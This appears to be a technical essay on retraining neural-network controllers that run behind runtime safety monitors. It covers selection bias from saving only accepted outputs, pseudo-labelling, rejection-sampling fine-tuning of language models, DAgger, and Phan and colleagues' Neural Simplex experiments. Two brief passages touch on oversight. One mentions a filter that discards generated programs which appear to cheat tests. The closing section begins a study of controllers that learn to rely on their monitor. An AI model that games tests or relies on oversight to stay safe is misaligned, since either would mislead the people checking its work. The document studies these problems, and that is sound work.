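As an invented example, assume that 8% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 20% would die without it, and the average for all patients is 11%. The records would reflect only the 8% rate, so a model trained on them would rate asthma patients as low-risk. A hospital that followed the model would send them home, where their risk is 20%. The prediction is accurate under the hospitals' usual practice but becomes wrong when someone uses it to change that practice.

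Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one data set, a network ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived in 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler model. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients, because they couldn't read the network and so couldn't tell what it had learned. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct that by changing one weight. They knew of ways to repair the network too, such as removing asthma from its inputs, but it might have learned other patterns of this kind that they didn't know about. For instance, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment.

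That caution looks justified. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues built two decades later learned the same asthma effect, and it also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. They suspect that earlier and more intensive care explains both. The model's graph for heart rate was nearly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. They found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range, because the people who compiled the data had entered normal rates as 0. The model would still have given a risk for a heart rate of 80, just as a controller gives a command in a tight corner even if its training data included no tight corners.

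A baseline controller can bias a log the way intensive care biased the pneumonia data. Each time a network steers a rover towards a wall, the baseline brakes and the rover doesn't crash. An engineer who trained a model on that log to predict collisions might conclude that driving close to walls is quite safe. If the engineer then relaxed the baseline's braking rule, the rover would lose the protection that had prevented those crashes.

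### When selection does no harm

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, sorts sample selection into four cases by what affects a variable s, which is 1 if an example enters the training set and 0 if it doesn't. If s depends on neither the input nor the target, the training set is a smaller random sample. If s depends only on the input, the targets at each input keep their usual distribution, so P(y|x, s = 1) = P(y|x). If s depends only on the target, correction methods exist, but a hard limit like the one in the slope example leaves them no high targets to work with. If s depends on both, Zadrozny sees no hope of learning the relation unless some further recorded variable accounts for the selection. The bail example is in the last group, because what the judge sees in the courtroom affects who is released and also predicts who returns.

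Selection on the input alone can therefore be harmless if every input has some chance of being saved and the model can represent the true relation between input and output. Under these conditions, the selected sample leads to the same answer as a random one as the amount of data grows. With limited data, estimates are less reliable where examples are scarce.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the true relation is x² and an engineer fits a straight line to ten points each at x = 1, 2 and 3. At x = 3, the line gives 8.67 instead of 9. If a filter leaves only one of the ten points at x = 3, the line gives 7.67 there, because the fit now depends mainly on the points at x = 1 and x = 2. A quadratic curve would have given 9 in both cases.

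Zadrozny tested this on a standard data set by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people, then measuring errors on everyone. With logistic regression, the gap in error between biased and unbiased training shrank as the training set grew. With naive Bayes, a method that assumes the inputs are unrelated to each other within each class, errors rose as biased data were added. Decision trees did well even though her analysis had suggested that the bias would make them less accurate. She didn't test neural networks. A large network trained to predict the target from the input resembles logistic regression in the relevant respect, so her argument suggests that this kind of selection would do it little harm given enough data, but this is an extrapolation.

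Testing is different, because a test result is an average over inputs and changes when their proportions change. From a set of charity donors, Zadrozny selected higher earners with probability 0.9 and lower earners with probability 0.3. Higher earners gave more, so the selected samples consistently overestimated the average gift until she weighted each donor to undo the selection.

The rover's saved data would mislead engineers in the same way. Suppose a new network makes mistakes on 1% of open-corridor scans, 5% of doorway scans and 40% of tight-corner scans, and its overall error rate in operation is 2.1%. If engineers write correct answers for the saved scans and test the network on those, they will measure an error rate of about 1.5%, even if the saved tight-corner scans are no easier than the unsaved ones.

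For a deterministic network with fixed bounds, the in-bounds filter meets the requirement that selection depend only on the input. It fails the requirement that every input have some chance of being saved, because Z(x) is 0 wherever the network breaches the bounds. Discarding the breaches does very little harm if they are scattered among accepted scans that call for similar commands, because a retrained network can fill the gaps from those scans. But if the breaches all come from one kind of corner, the saved data contain nothing from which the network could learn to take that corner.

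## Training a network on its own accepted outputs

The second premise is that a network improves when it trains on outputs it already produces. Whether this is true depends on how the network generates those outputs. A controller that produces one fixed output for each input learns nothing from its own saved input-output pairs unless engineers add something to them.

### Why fixed outputs teach nothing

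Suppose a network with weights θ₀ produced the saved outputs, so that yᵢ = π_θ₀(xᵢ), and engineers retrain it from those same weights using the squared-error loss. At the start of training,

L(θ₀) = (1/N) Σ (π_θ₀(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² = 0

∇L(θ₀) = (2/N) Σ (π_θ₀(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇π_θ₀(xᵢ) = 0

The difference between the network's output and its target is zero, and this difference is a factor of every term in both sums. The gradient ∇L, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, is therefore also zero, so training leaves the weights unchanged.

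The oven network that commanded 230 °C already outputs its target, so there is no error to correct. Adding a million more saved pairs would not change this, because each of them would also have zero error.

In practice, the gradient may not be zero. If the weights have changed since the network produced the pairs, training pulls the network back towards its earlier outputs. If engineers start again from random weights, the best the new network can do on the saved inputs is to copy the old one. Training on Abeloe's slightly altered copies of each input also produces a gradient, but it makes wrong outputs more stable as well as right ones.

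### Saved pairs as an anchor

Saved pairs are more useful when engineers mix them with new training data. The total loss is then L_new + λL_old, where L_old measures how far the network's outputs have moved from the saved ones and λ sets how much that counts. L_old starts at zero, so at first only the new data change the weights. Once those changes alter the outputs on the saved inputs, L_old rises and pulls the outputs back toward their saved values.

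Li and Hoiem used this method in *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) to teach an image classifier new categories without the pictures from its original training. They recorded the old network's outputs on the new pictures, then trained it to keep giving those outputs while it learned the new labels. In one test, they taught 200 kinds of bird to a network that recognised 1,000 kinds of object with 57.0% accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network) reduced its accuracy on the original objects to 50.9%. With the recorded outputs, accuracy fell only to 54.7%, and the network did about as well on the birds as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. The method worked less well when the new pictures were handwritten digits, which have little in common with the original objects. Accuracy on the objects fell to 49.8%, compared with 47.0% under ordinary fine-tuning.

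An operator's saved pairs should make a better anchor than pictures of digits, because their inputs come from the machine's own work. Leaving out the breaches also makes sense, since the anchor would otherwise help preserve a command for 300 °C. But the anchor also preserves false accepts, which are wrong outputs that pass the check. If an expert corrects the 230 °C command to 180 °C but the old pair stays in the training set with equal weight, the squared error is smallest at 205 °C.

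### When the network samples its outputs

Language models assign a probability to each possible output and draw one according to those probabilities. Some controllers do the same during training. Let π(a|x) be the probability of output a for input x. The acceptance rate Z(x) is the total probability of the outputs that would pass the check. Among the saved outputs for x, each accepted output a appears with frequency π(a|x)/Z(x), and rejected outputs don't appear.

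Engineers usually train such a network to maximise the average log-probability of the saved outputs. That average is highest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. With enough data and a network flexible enough to fit them exactly, the result is

π_new(a|x) = π(a|x)/Z(x) if the check accepts a, and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a rover at a doorway goes straight with probability 0.5, bears slightly right with probability 0.3, and turns left into the frame with probability 0.2. The monitor rejects only the left turn, so it accepts an output with probability Z = 0.8. After the network is retrained to fit the accepted outputs exactly, the rover goes straight with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, bears slightly right with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and never turns left.

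Filtering therefore teaches a network that samples its outputs to stop producing commands that the monitor would have blocked, and the monitor's rule becomes part of the weights. But the odds between the accepted commands stay at five to three, even if bearing right is much better. A command that the old network never produced still has a probability of zero. If Z(x) is zero, no outputs were saved for that input, so the formula doesn't apply. After an exact fit, another round with the same check would change nothing, because every output would already pass.

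Training doesn't have to reach an exact fit to help. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves, following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, that fine-tuning on filtered outputs maximises a lower bound on the expected reward, here the acceptance rate. Let u = π_new(a|x)/π(a|x). The new acceptance rate is the average of u over outputs drawn from the old network, with rejected outputs counting as 0. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, the average of 1 + log u, computed the same way, cannot exceed the new acceptance rate. Raising the log-probability of the saved outputs raises this bound. At the start, u = 1 and the bound equals the acceptance rate, so any training that raises the bound must also raise the acceptance rate. Whether the network's decisions also improve depends on what the check tests.

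In practice, networks have limited capacity and training time, so the mix of inputs in the data matters. Saved inputs occur in proportion to d(x)Z(x). If two situations are equally common and the check accepts 90% of outputs in one and 10% in the other, 90% of the saved pairs come from the easier situation. Fitting the saved pairs exactly would raise the acceptance rate by 10 percentage points in the easier situation and 90 in the harder one, so most of the data come from the situation with less room for improvement.

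One remedy is to keep sampling answers to each question until a fixed number are correct, so that hard questions contribute as many examples as easy ones. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that this maximises the average logarithm of the success rate, but finds no clear reason to prefer the logarithm. Sampling this way also takes many attempts, about 11 for ten accepted outputs in the easier situation and 100 in the harder one. A language model can answer the same question 100 times, but a rover would have to take the same corner 100 times, and its baseline controller would have to step in on about 90 of them.

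*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) tests a way to get more hard problems into the training data with less compute. Injecting random vectors into a language model made its answers more varied, so it solved more of the hard problems at least once. A model trained on these correct answers scored 1.66 percentage points higher than one trained on correct answers from ordinary sampling. The gain was small, but it came from solving more hard problems, the kind an in-bounds filter tends to remove.

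### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

Training a network on its own predictions is an old idea in image and text classification, where researchers call it self-training. They train a network on a small labelled set, run it on many unlabelled examples, and use its predictions as training labels, called pseudo-labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) describes Vladimir Vapnik's 1995 method as an early version of self-training.

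A classifier gives a probability for each class. If those exact probabilities serve as the training targets, the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. Many methods round the prediction instead, so a picture that the network rated 70% likely to be a cat gets the target "100% cat". This changes the weights, but it makes the network more confident without adding any evidence that the picture shows a cat.

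Many methods also discard predictions below a confidence threshold, such as 95%. This resembles the in-bounds filter, but it relies on the network's own confidence, so it accepts mistakes made with high confidence. Bounds that engineers set independently are better in this respect, because the network's confidence doesn't affect whether an output passes.

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), Arazo, Ortego and colleagues say confirmation bias occurs when a network overfits to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, using the labels of 500 pictures and pseudo-labels for the rest. The loss included a term that favoured confident predictions. The network got 52.4% of the validation pictures wrong and became more certain of its wrong answers as training went on. With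 4,000 labelled pictures, the error was 11.4%.

In a separate comparison, a network trained on only the 500 labelled pictures had an error rate of 43.6%. The two error rates come from different test pictures and somewhat different training settings, but they suggest that the plain pseudo-labels increased the error.

Arazo and colleagues then made two changes. They blended pairs of pictures together with their labels, which discourages extreme confidence, and they put at least 16 labelled pictures in every batch of 100. With 500 labels, the changes together cut the error from 52.4% to 13.7%. Another type of network still had an error of 29.5% with the same changes, so they don't solve the problem for every network.

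*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that confirmation bias gets worse as labels become scarcer. An operator who retrains only on in-bounds pairs adds no independent labels. Mixing in Abeloe's foundation data set would help in the same way as the 16 labelled pictures, at least in situations the original data covered.

Theory explains how pseudo-labels can still produce a network better than the one that made them. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* assumes that the examples in each class are well connected. Two examples are neighbours if they differ only slightly, and any small group of examples in a class must have a neighbourhood at least c times its size, for some c > 1. A small cluster of mislabelled examples then always borders on other examples of the same class. Training must also push the network to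 give neighbours the same output, so that correct labels around the cluster can override the wrong ones inside it. This works only if wrong labels start in the minority and neighbours rarely belong to different classes. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a similar result for linear classifiers, which reach the right rule with fewer labels if they start close enough to it and have enough unlabelled data.

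A rover in an open corridor may come close to meeting these conditions, because similar scans usually call for similar commands. Near an obstacle, similar scans may call for different commands. Phan and colleagues' rover, for example, can be safe holding full speed at one distance and unsafe a centimetre closer. Training the network to give the same command for neighbouring scans would blur that boundary. The conditions also fail in a tight corner where the network breaches on almost every scan, because there are hardly any correct outputs nearby to override the wrong ones.

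### Language models that learn from their own correct answers

The strongest evidence for training on accepted outputs comes from language models that solve mathematics and programming problems. *STaR* (2022) describes an early method for questions with known answers. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and the training program keeps the reasoning if the answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the program gives the model the correct one as a hint and has it write reasoning that leads to that answer. Engineers fine-tune the model on both kinds of reasoning and repeat the process. The hints put hard questions back into the training data, which an in-bounds filter cannot do because it has no correct answers.

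STaR needs a model with some initial ability. GPT-2, a much weaker early model, could not begin to improve even on arithmetic. The method also has trouble with yes-or-no questions, because a model can guess the right answer and poor reasoning often ends up in the training data. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR often improves accuracy but makes calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, much worse.

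Another early method, ReST-EM, alternates between collecting outputs that pass the check and fitting the model to them. It produced significant gains in mathematics and programming, although *Beyond Human Data* (2023) warns that it needs some care to avoid overfitting. *BRiTE* (2025) places many later methods in the same family. Most researchers use the term rejection-sampling fine-tuning for the general approach of sampling several answers to each problem, discarding the wrong ones, and training on the rest.

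*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with reinforcement learning. In each iteration, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems drawn from a collection of about 860,000, and a program checked them against the known solutions. Training on the correct answers alone raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 23.6% to 52.3%. Limiting the size of each update and correcting for answers that came from slightly older weights raised it to 56.1%. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that also learns from wrong answers, reached 56.3%. The results followed the same pattern on a smaller Llama model.

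*MusaCoder* (2026) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning of a model that writes low-level programs for graphics processors. A filter discards programs that fail to compile, crash, give inaccurate numbers or appear to cheat the tests, and the rest become training targets.

Training on accepted outputs can work very well, but checking an answer against a known solution separates right from wrong, which a typical in-bounds filter, such as an oven's temperature limit, cannot do. The language models also sampled their answers and could attempt each problem several times without harming anyone. A controller that always gives the same output for the same input, and is filtered by loose bounds, has none of these advantages, so the results are weak evidence of whether it would improve.

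### What the wrong answers contribute

Xiong and colleagues also found a drawback to using only correct answers. The improved version of their method learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but then it slowed and GRPO overtook it. They attribute this to a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. A model with low entropy keeps producing much the same reasoning, so it seldom finds new ways to solve a problem. When they changed the update limits to keep entropy higher, the Llama model did better later in training.

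Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the effects of training on right and wrong answers. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only by raising the probability of its correct answers, and another only by lowering the probability of its wrong ones. Both were trained on 7,500 problems, with eight answers to each. The table shows the percentage of test problems each version solved at least once within a given number of attempts.

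| Training | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 | 83.7 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 96.9 |
| Both (PPO, a standard method) | 76.6 | 86.7 | 96.3 |
| Both, with correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 87.1 | 96.7 |

Training only on correct answers improved the model's first attempt, but with as few as four attempts per problem it solved fewer problems than the original model. Training only on wrong answers improved the first attempt slightly more, and with 256 attempts the model solved no fewer problems than the original.

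In theory, the two kinds of training have the same goal, because lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises that of correct ones by the same amount. The difference must therefore come from how training works with a few sampled answers at a time. Zhu and colleagues' formulas show how this can happen in the doorway example. If the rover goes straight and training reinforces that command, the score behind its probability rises by 0.25 (times the step size). The score for bearing right, which is also a good command, falls by 0.15, more than the 0.10 drop for turning left, the bad one. If the rover instead turns left and training penalises that, the score for turning left falls by 0.16, and the scores for both good commands rise, by 0.10 for going straight and 0.06 for bearing right.

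This result has limits. Zhu and colleagues used only Qwen models, which are already strong at mathematics, and performance declined when they trained on wrong answers alone for hundreds of steps. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that negative examples can make training fail catastrophically, while removing them keeps it stable. Xiong and colleagues found that problems on which every sampled answer was wrong were particularly harmful to their Llama model, and that discarding those problems helped more than any other change they tested. This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' success with wrong answers alone, but the Llama model started out much weaker, so it may have had few good alternatives to shift towards when its wrong answers were penalised.

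A rover gets only one attempt at a corner, so the first column of the table matters most for a single round of retraining. In that column, correct answers alone gave most of the benefit. The loss of variety matters more if the retrained network then produces the training data for the next network. *MusaCoder* limits the loss by keeping several working programs for each task and choosing among them at random during training. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) trains a model on attempts that are deliberately different from one another, which helps it solve more problems when it has many attempts. When the model was trained on attempts it had generated independently, its success rate with 100 or more attempts changed by only 0.7, 1.8 and −3.4 points.

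Variety is hard to measure because a model can solve a problem on all eight attempts by giving the same correct solution each time, as *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out. Lost variety is also hard to restore. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) cites work by Karouzos and colleagues showing that changing how a trained model samples its answers cannot reverse the loss on its own.

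Wrong answers can also help show what has gone wrong. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found that on some problems a model failed often but gave nearly the same wrong answer each time, while on others its mistakes varied widely. An oven that always commands 300 °C for the same dish probably has one specific fault, while scattered commands suggest that the network never learned what to do. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from random errors. An in-bounds filter discards both kinds of error, including a command one degree over the limit.

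A controller that samples its commands could learn from its breaches in the way Zhu and colleagues describe, if the log kept both the input and the rejected command. A deterministic controller could not learn from them through a squared-error loss with its sign reversed to push the network away from 300 °C, because the network's output initially equals the recorded command and the gradient is therefore zero.

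## Unsafe situations missing from a safe log

An in-bounds filter discards rejected commands on the grounds that they are useless as training targets, but it also discards what happens after the rejection. On Phan and colleagues' rover, the baseline controller drives from the rejection until the rover is well clear of obstacles, so a log of the network's accepted outputs has no example of the network recovering from a state in which the monitor had to intervene. The log does contain small corrections, such as steering back towards the middle of a corridor.

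A retrained network may need to know what to do in out-of-bounds states even if the network that produced the log never reached them. If the retrained network behaves even slightly differently, it will visit slightly different states, and its errors can build on each other until it goes out of bounds.

### How small errors compound

Researchers have studied this problem closely in imitation learning, where a network learns from an expert's recorded commands. Suppose that, in the states the expert visited, the network's command differs from the expert's with a small average probability ε. If the network kept meeting those states, it would make an average of Tε mistakes over a task of T steps. But its first mistake may take the machine somewhere the expert never went. Because ε was measured on the expert's states, it can't be used to predict the network's errors there. In the worst case, every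 later command is wrong too.

Let εₜ be the network's error rate at step t, measured on the expert's states. The probability that the network makes its first mistake at step t is at most εₜ. In the worst case, it also makes a mistake at every later step, for a total of at most T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T). The average of the εₜ is ε, so their sum is Tε and the bound is T × Tε = T²ε.

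Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state this result, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper, as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of a task, π is the network, π* is the expert, and each step costs between 0 and 1. They note that on some tasks the extra cost grows with the square of T, so nobody can improve the bound in general.

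The table shows the expected number of mistakes for an error rate of 0.01. The second column is for a network that keeps this error rate in every state it reaches. The third is for a network that errs with probability 0.01 at each step until its first mistake, then gets every later step wrong.

| Steps, T | Errors don't compound, Tε | Never recovers from a mistake | Upper bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
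| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

For the rover, 100 steps is ten seconds of driving. The upper bound at that length is 100 mistakes, which is every step. The network that never recovers makes 37. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In the chain its formula describes, each new error flips the later outputs from right to wrong or back again. The formula gives about 29 mistakes for the same error rate and number of steps. All three figures are far above the single mistake that the error rate seems to imply.

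When an operator retrains a network on its own in-bounds pairs, the previous network and its monitor serve as the expert. If the engineers add new data or start from fresh weights, the new network will sometimes act differently from the old one and can reach states that the log doesn't cover. If the baseline is still active, the rover won't crash, but the baseline may have to take over more often.

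### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy they named DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert controls the machine, and a first network trains on the states the expert met and the commands the expert gave.
2. The network controls the machine, and a program records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right command for each of those states.
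4. The program adds these states and the expert's commands to all the earlier data and trains a new network on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers keep whichever network does best in validation.

Like an in-bounds filter, DAgger takes its inputs from the network's own operation, but it keeps the inputs that the network handled badly and takes all its targets from the expert.

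The proof that this gives linear growth has two parts. The first part considers a network with error rate ε in the states that it reaches itself. Imagine that the network controls the machine for the first few steps and the expert takes over for the rest. Moving the handover one step later can add cost only if the network's command at that step differs from the expert's. Let u be the most that one such command can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end, one step at a time, then adds at most uTε:

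J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The second part shows that DAgger finds such a network. In each round, the program measures the current network's error in the states that this network reached. Training on all the data so far is an established method in online learning theory, called "follow the leader". Under suitable conditions, the average error over many rounds comes close to ε_N, the error of the best single network chosen in hindsight for all N rounds. At least one of the networks must do as well as the average, and its error was measured in its own states, so its extra cost is at most uTε_N plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

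With T = 100, an error rate of 0.01 and u = 1, this comes to one mistake plus the constant, compared with 100 under the bound for plain imitation. u = 1 applies when performance is measured only by disagreement with the expert. If each wrong command takes five steps to correct, the figure is 5. If a single wrong command can ruin the rest of the task, as when a rover drives off a staircase, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is then no better than the one for plain imitation.

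The guarantee also rests on several assumptions. An expert must be able to give the right command in any state the network reaches. A single network must be able to match the expert in all of those states, which are more varied than the expert's own, so using 0.01 for both methods favors DAgger. The simplest version of the proof assumes unlimited driving in every round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds in the basic guarantee grows with about T² instead of T. Finally, the loss must be strongly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with one lowest point, or the training method must have a similar guarantee of its own. A neural network's loss generally isn't convex in its weights, so DAgger is still a sensible method for training one, but this proof doesn't cover that use.

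Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with simple linear models. In one test, a program steered a kart around a video-game track that floats in space, using a small image of the scene, and a human expert supplied the correct steering. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 examples. When the expert drove every lap, the program kept falling off no matter how many laps it trained on. The expert's laps were very similar and included no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the program almost never fell after five rounds and didn't fall at all after 15.

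In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. A controller trained only on the expert's play would run up to an obstacle and get stuck, because no example showed what to do next to one. DAgger's controller also got stuck in the early rounds, but DAgger added these situations to the training data with the expert's choice of action, and the controller learned to get free. It travelled 2,980 units on average, in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and 3,030 when the expert also took some of the actions in the early rounds. Ross and colleagues think this may be because the expert moved Mario along, whereas the controller collected many examples from the same spot when it played alone.

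Errors compound much less when an output has little influence on the next input. Ross and colleagues also had a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using the picture of each letter and its own guess at the previous one. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this only to 85.5%. Steering a rover is much more like steering the kart than like reading these words, because each command changes everything the rover's sensors measure next.

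Step 2 of DAgger is risky on a real machine because a half-trained network takes control. The kart went back to the middle of the track after each fall, but a rover may not survive one. A runtime monitor would prevent the falls, but it would also stop the network from reaching the states that DAgger needs.

### Substituted commands and penalised mistakes

In a guarded machine, the baseline controller could take the expert's place, since it supplies a safe command each time the monitor rejects the network's. Phan and colleagues considered using these commands as supervised targets but were wary, because a network trained to copy the baseline may lose performance. They tested a related idea in reinforcement learning, on a simulated cart that has to move to keep a pendulum upright.

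The cart had to stay within 1 m of the centre and below 1 m/s, and the pendulum within 15 degrees of vertical. Phan and colleagues call a command unrecoverable if it would take the system out of the recoverable region in one step. They compared two ways to handle such commands in training:

- **Substitution.** The baseline's command replaced the unrecoverable one, both on the pendulum and in the training data, and the run continued.
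- **Penalty.** The network's unrecoverable command went into the training data with a penalty but never reached the pendulum. Safe commands then brought the run to an end, and these did not enter the training data.

They tried both with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, and trained each controller for a million steps. They tested every controller from the same 1,000 random starting states. Each test run ended at the controller's first unrecoverable command or after 500 steps.

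| Training method | Algorithm | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Average steps | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | TRPO | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15 | 113 |
| Substitution | DDPG | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15 | 62 |
| Penalty | TRPO | 0 of 1,000 | 500 | 4,604 |
| Penalty | DDPG | 0 of 1,000 | 500 | 4,596 |

They also tried random safe commands as substitutes, in case the baseline's commands were too uniform. With both algorithms, every test run again ended in an unrecoverable command.

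The likely reason is that substitution removes the evidence that unrecoverable commands are bad. DDPG, for instance, trains a second network to estimate how much future reward each command will bring, and adjusts the controller towards commands with high estimates. If the data contain no unrecoverable commands, nothing corrects a mistaken high estimate for one of them. The controller can keep proposing such a command during training because the monitor replaces it and the run continues, but in the test the first such command ends the run.

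The two methods differ both in what they store and in whether a run stops after an unrecoverable command, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Stopping may matter a good deal. Phan and colleagues describe the penalty as a negative reward, but their pendulum formula gives an unrecoverable command a reward of 0, while a good step earns close to 10. Most of the punishment therefore probably comes from losing the rewards from the rest of the run. Phan and colleagues also describe only one training experiment for each method and algorithm, although the results are so lopsided that chance is an unlikely explanation.

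Substitution and the in-bounds filter both keep the network's unsafe commands out of the training data. Substitution replaces each one with a safe command, so the data still include the situation and an acceptable response to it. The in-bounds filter drops both the situation and the command, so it provides even less information than substitution, which failed here. That doesn't prove the filter would fail in the same way, because these controllers learned from scratch by reinforcement, whereas an operator using the filter would normally retrain a network that already works.

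### Retraining while the baseline is in control

Phan and colleagues also used the penalty method to retrain networks during operation. While the baseline is in control, the network runs in shadow mode, and a program simulates where each of the network's commands would have taken the machine after one step. The program then calculates the reward, with a large penalty if the command was unrecoverable, and adds the result to the training data. The network can therefore learn from its mistakes near an obstacle without the rover carrying them out.

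This relies on a model of the machine that is accurate for at least one step, which the monitor already needs for its own check. Adding random noise to the network's commands in the stored samples made the retraining more effective, and so did collecting samples at every step instead of only while the baseline was in control. Phan and colleagues attribute both gains to more varied data, and an in-bounds filter reduces that variety.

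In the rover test, the penalty for an unrecoverable command was 20,000 points and the reward for reaching the target was 10,000. Every other step carried a small penalty that increased with the rover's distance from the target. The network first trained for five million steps. It then drove from 10,000 random starting points, with the baseline ready to take over. The baseline took over in 456 of these runs and was in control for 70,974 steps in total, or about two hours of simulated driving. The network was updated once at each of those steps. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the baseline from 1,000 starting points. For comparison, they also gave the original network more of its ordinary training.

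| Training | Unrecoverable command | Ran out of time | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| Plus 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| Plus 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| Plus 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| Plus 71,000 ordinary updates | 108 | 224 | 668 |
| Plus 3 million ordinary updates | 78 | 43 | 879 |

The retraining updates helped far more than the ordinary ones, even though there were over 40 times as many ordinary updates. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the retraining data, which contained more unrecoverable commands and came mostly from states near the switching boundary, while ordinary training runs started from random places. If they are right, the most valuable data for this rover came from the moments that an in-bounds filter leaves out. The test didn't include a network retrained only on in-bounds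 pairs, so it doesn't show how much worse such a network would have performed. The obstacles also stayed in the same positions throughout training and testing.

The results for a simulated artificial pancreas support the same conclusion. Insulin is a difficult case because a controller cannot take back a dose that is too large. The baseline can only switch off the pump, so a state is recoverable only if the patient's blood glucose would stay at or above 4 mmol/L with the pump off. Phan and colleagues stopped the initial training early to imitate a controller whose training doesn't match the patient. The baseline had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the guard, the original network gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained one gave none. The retrained network's average reward was also 2.9 times the original's.

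They ran the same kind of test on an undertrained pendulum controller. The number of test runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 976 in 1,000 to none, after the baseline had taken over in only 28 of 2,000 runs. Some of these improvements are large because the networks started out poor. The pancreas controller also had access to the full state of the simulated patient, including the insulin in the blood, and the patient followed the simulator's equations exactly. A model of a real patient would be less accurate, so a simulated step could give a dangerous dose a good score.

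### A microgrid, and a qualification

In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022), Damare, Roy and colleagues, including two of the Neural Simplex researchers, later applied the method to a microgrid, a small power network that can run separately from the main grid. A neural network regulates the output voltage of a set of solar panels, and that voltage has to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The baseline is a conventional voltage controller, and the system makes a decision every 3.2 milliseconds.

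This network was well trained, and the monitor rejected no commands in 100 ordinary runs in each of three grid configurations. To find breaches to learn from, the researchers used an attack program that slightly alters a starting state in the direction most likely to make the network err. From 100,000 starting states, it found only eight that led to a breach in the first configuration, six in the second and five in the third. An in-bounds log from this network would have been almost complete but would have contained no trace of these weak points.

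Damare and colleagues then started the network from each of these states and retrained it while the baseline was in control. When the baseline kept control for the shortest of the three times tested, the retrained networks still failed from some of the states. With the two longer times they failed from none, even though the baseline had been in control for less than half a second in total. The test used the same states as the retraining, so it shows that the method can repair a fault someone has already found, but not whether it helps with faults that the attack program missed.

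Damare and colleagues also compared two sources of retraining data: shadow mode, which uses the network's own commands and a one-step simulation, and the baseline's actual commands with the rewards that followed. Both helped about equally, and they prefer the second because it needs no simulation. This seems to contradict the pendulum experiment, in which training on the baseline's commands failed completely.

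The two results are compatible, though. In the microgrid, the training data included the baseline's commands as well as the rejected ones, each with a penalty of 1,000 points for the rejected command. The researchers also kept the original training data, in which unrecoverable commands were also penalised. In the pendulum experiment, the baseline's commands replaced the bad ones, and the controller learned from scratch. Safe examples from another controller can therefore be useful, provided the network also has some record of what went wrong.

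### Learning to depend on the monitor

A network that trains behind a monitor may learn to rely on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to find out how often this happens. They used a pendulum and two simulated spacecraft-docking tasks, one in two dimensions and one in three. They trained ten controllers for each set-up, each with a different random seed, because reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs. When they tried to reproduce earlier comparisons of safe training methods under fair conditions, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

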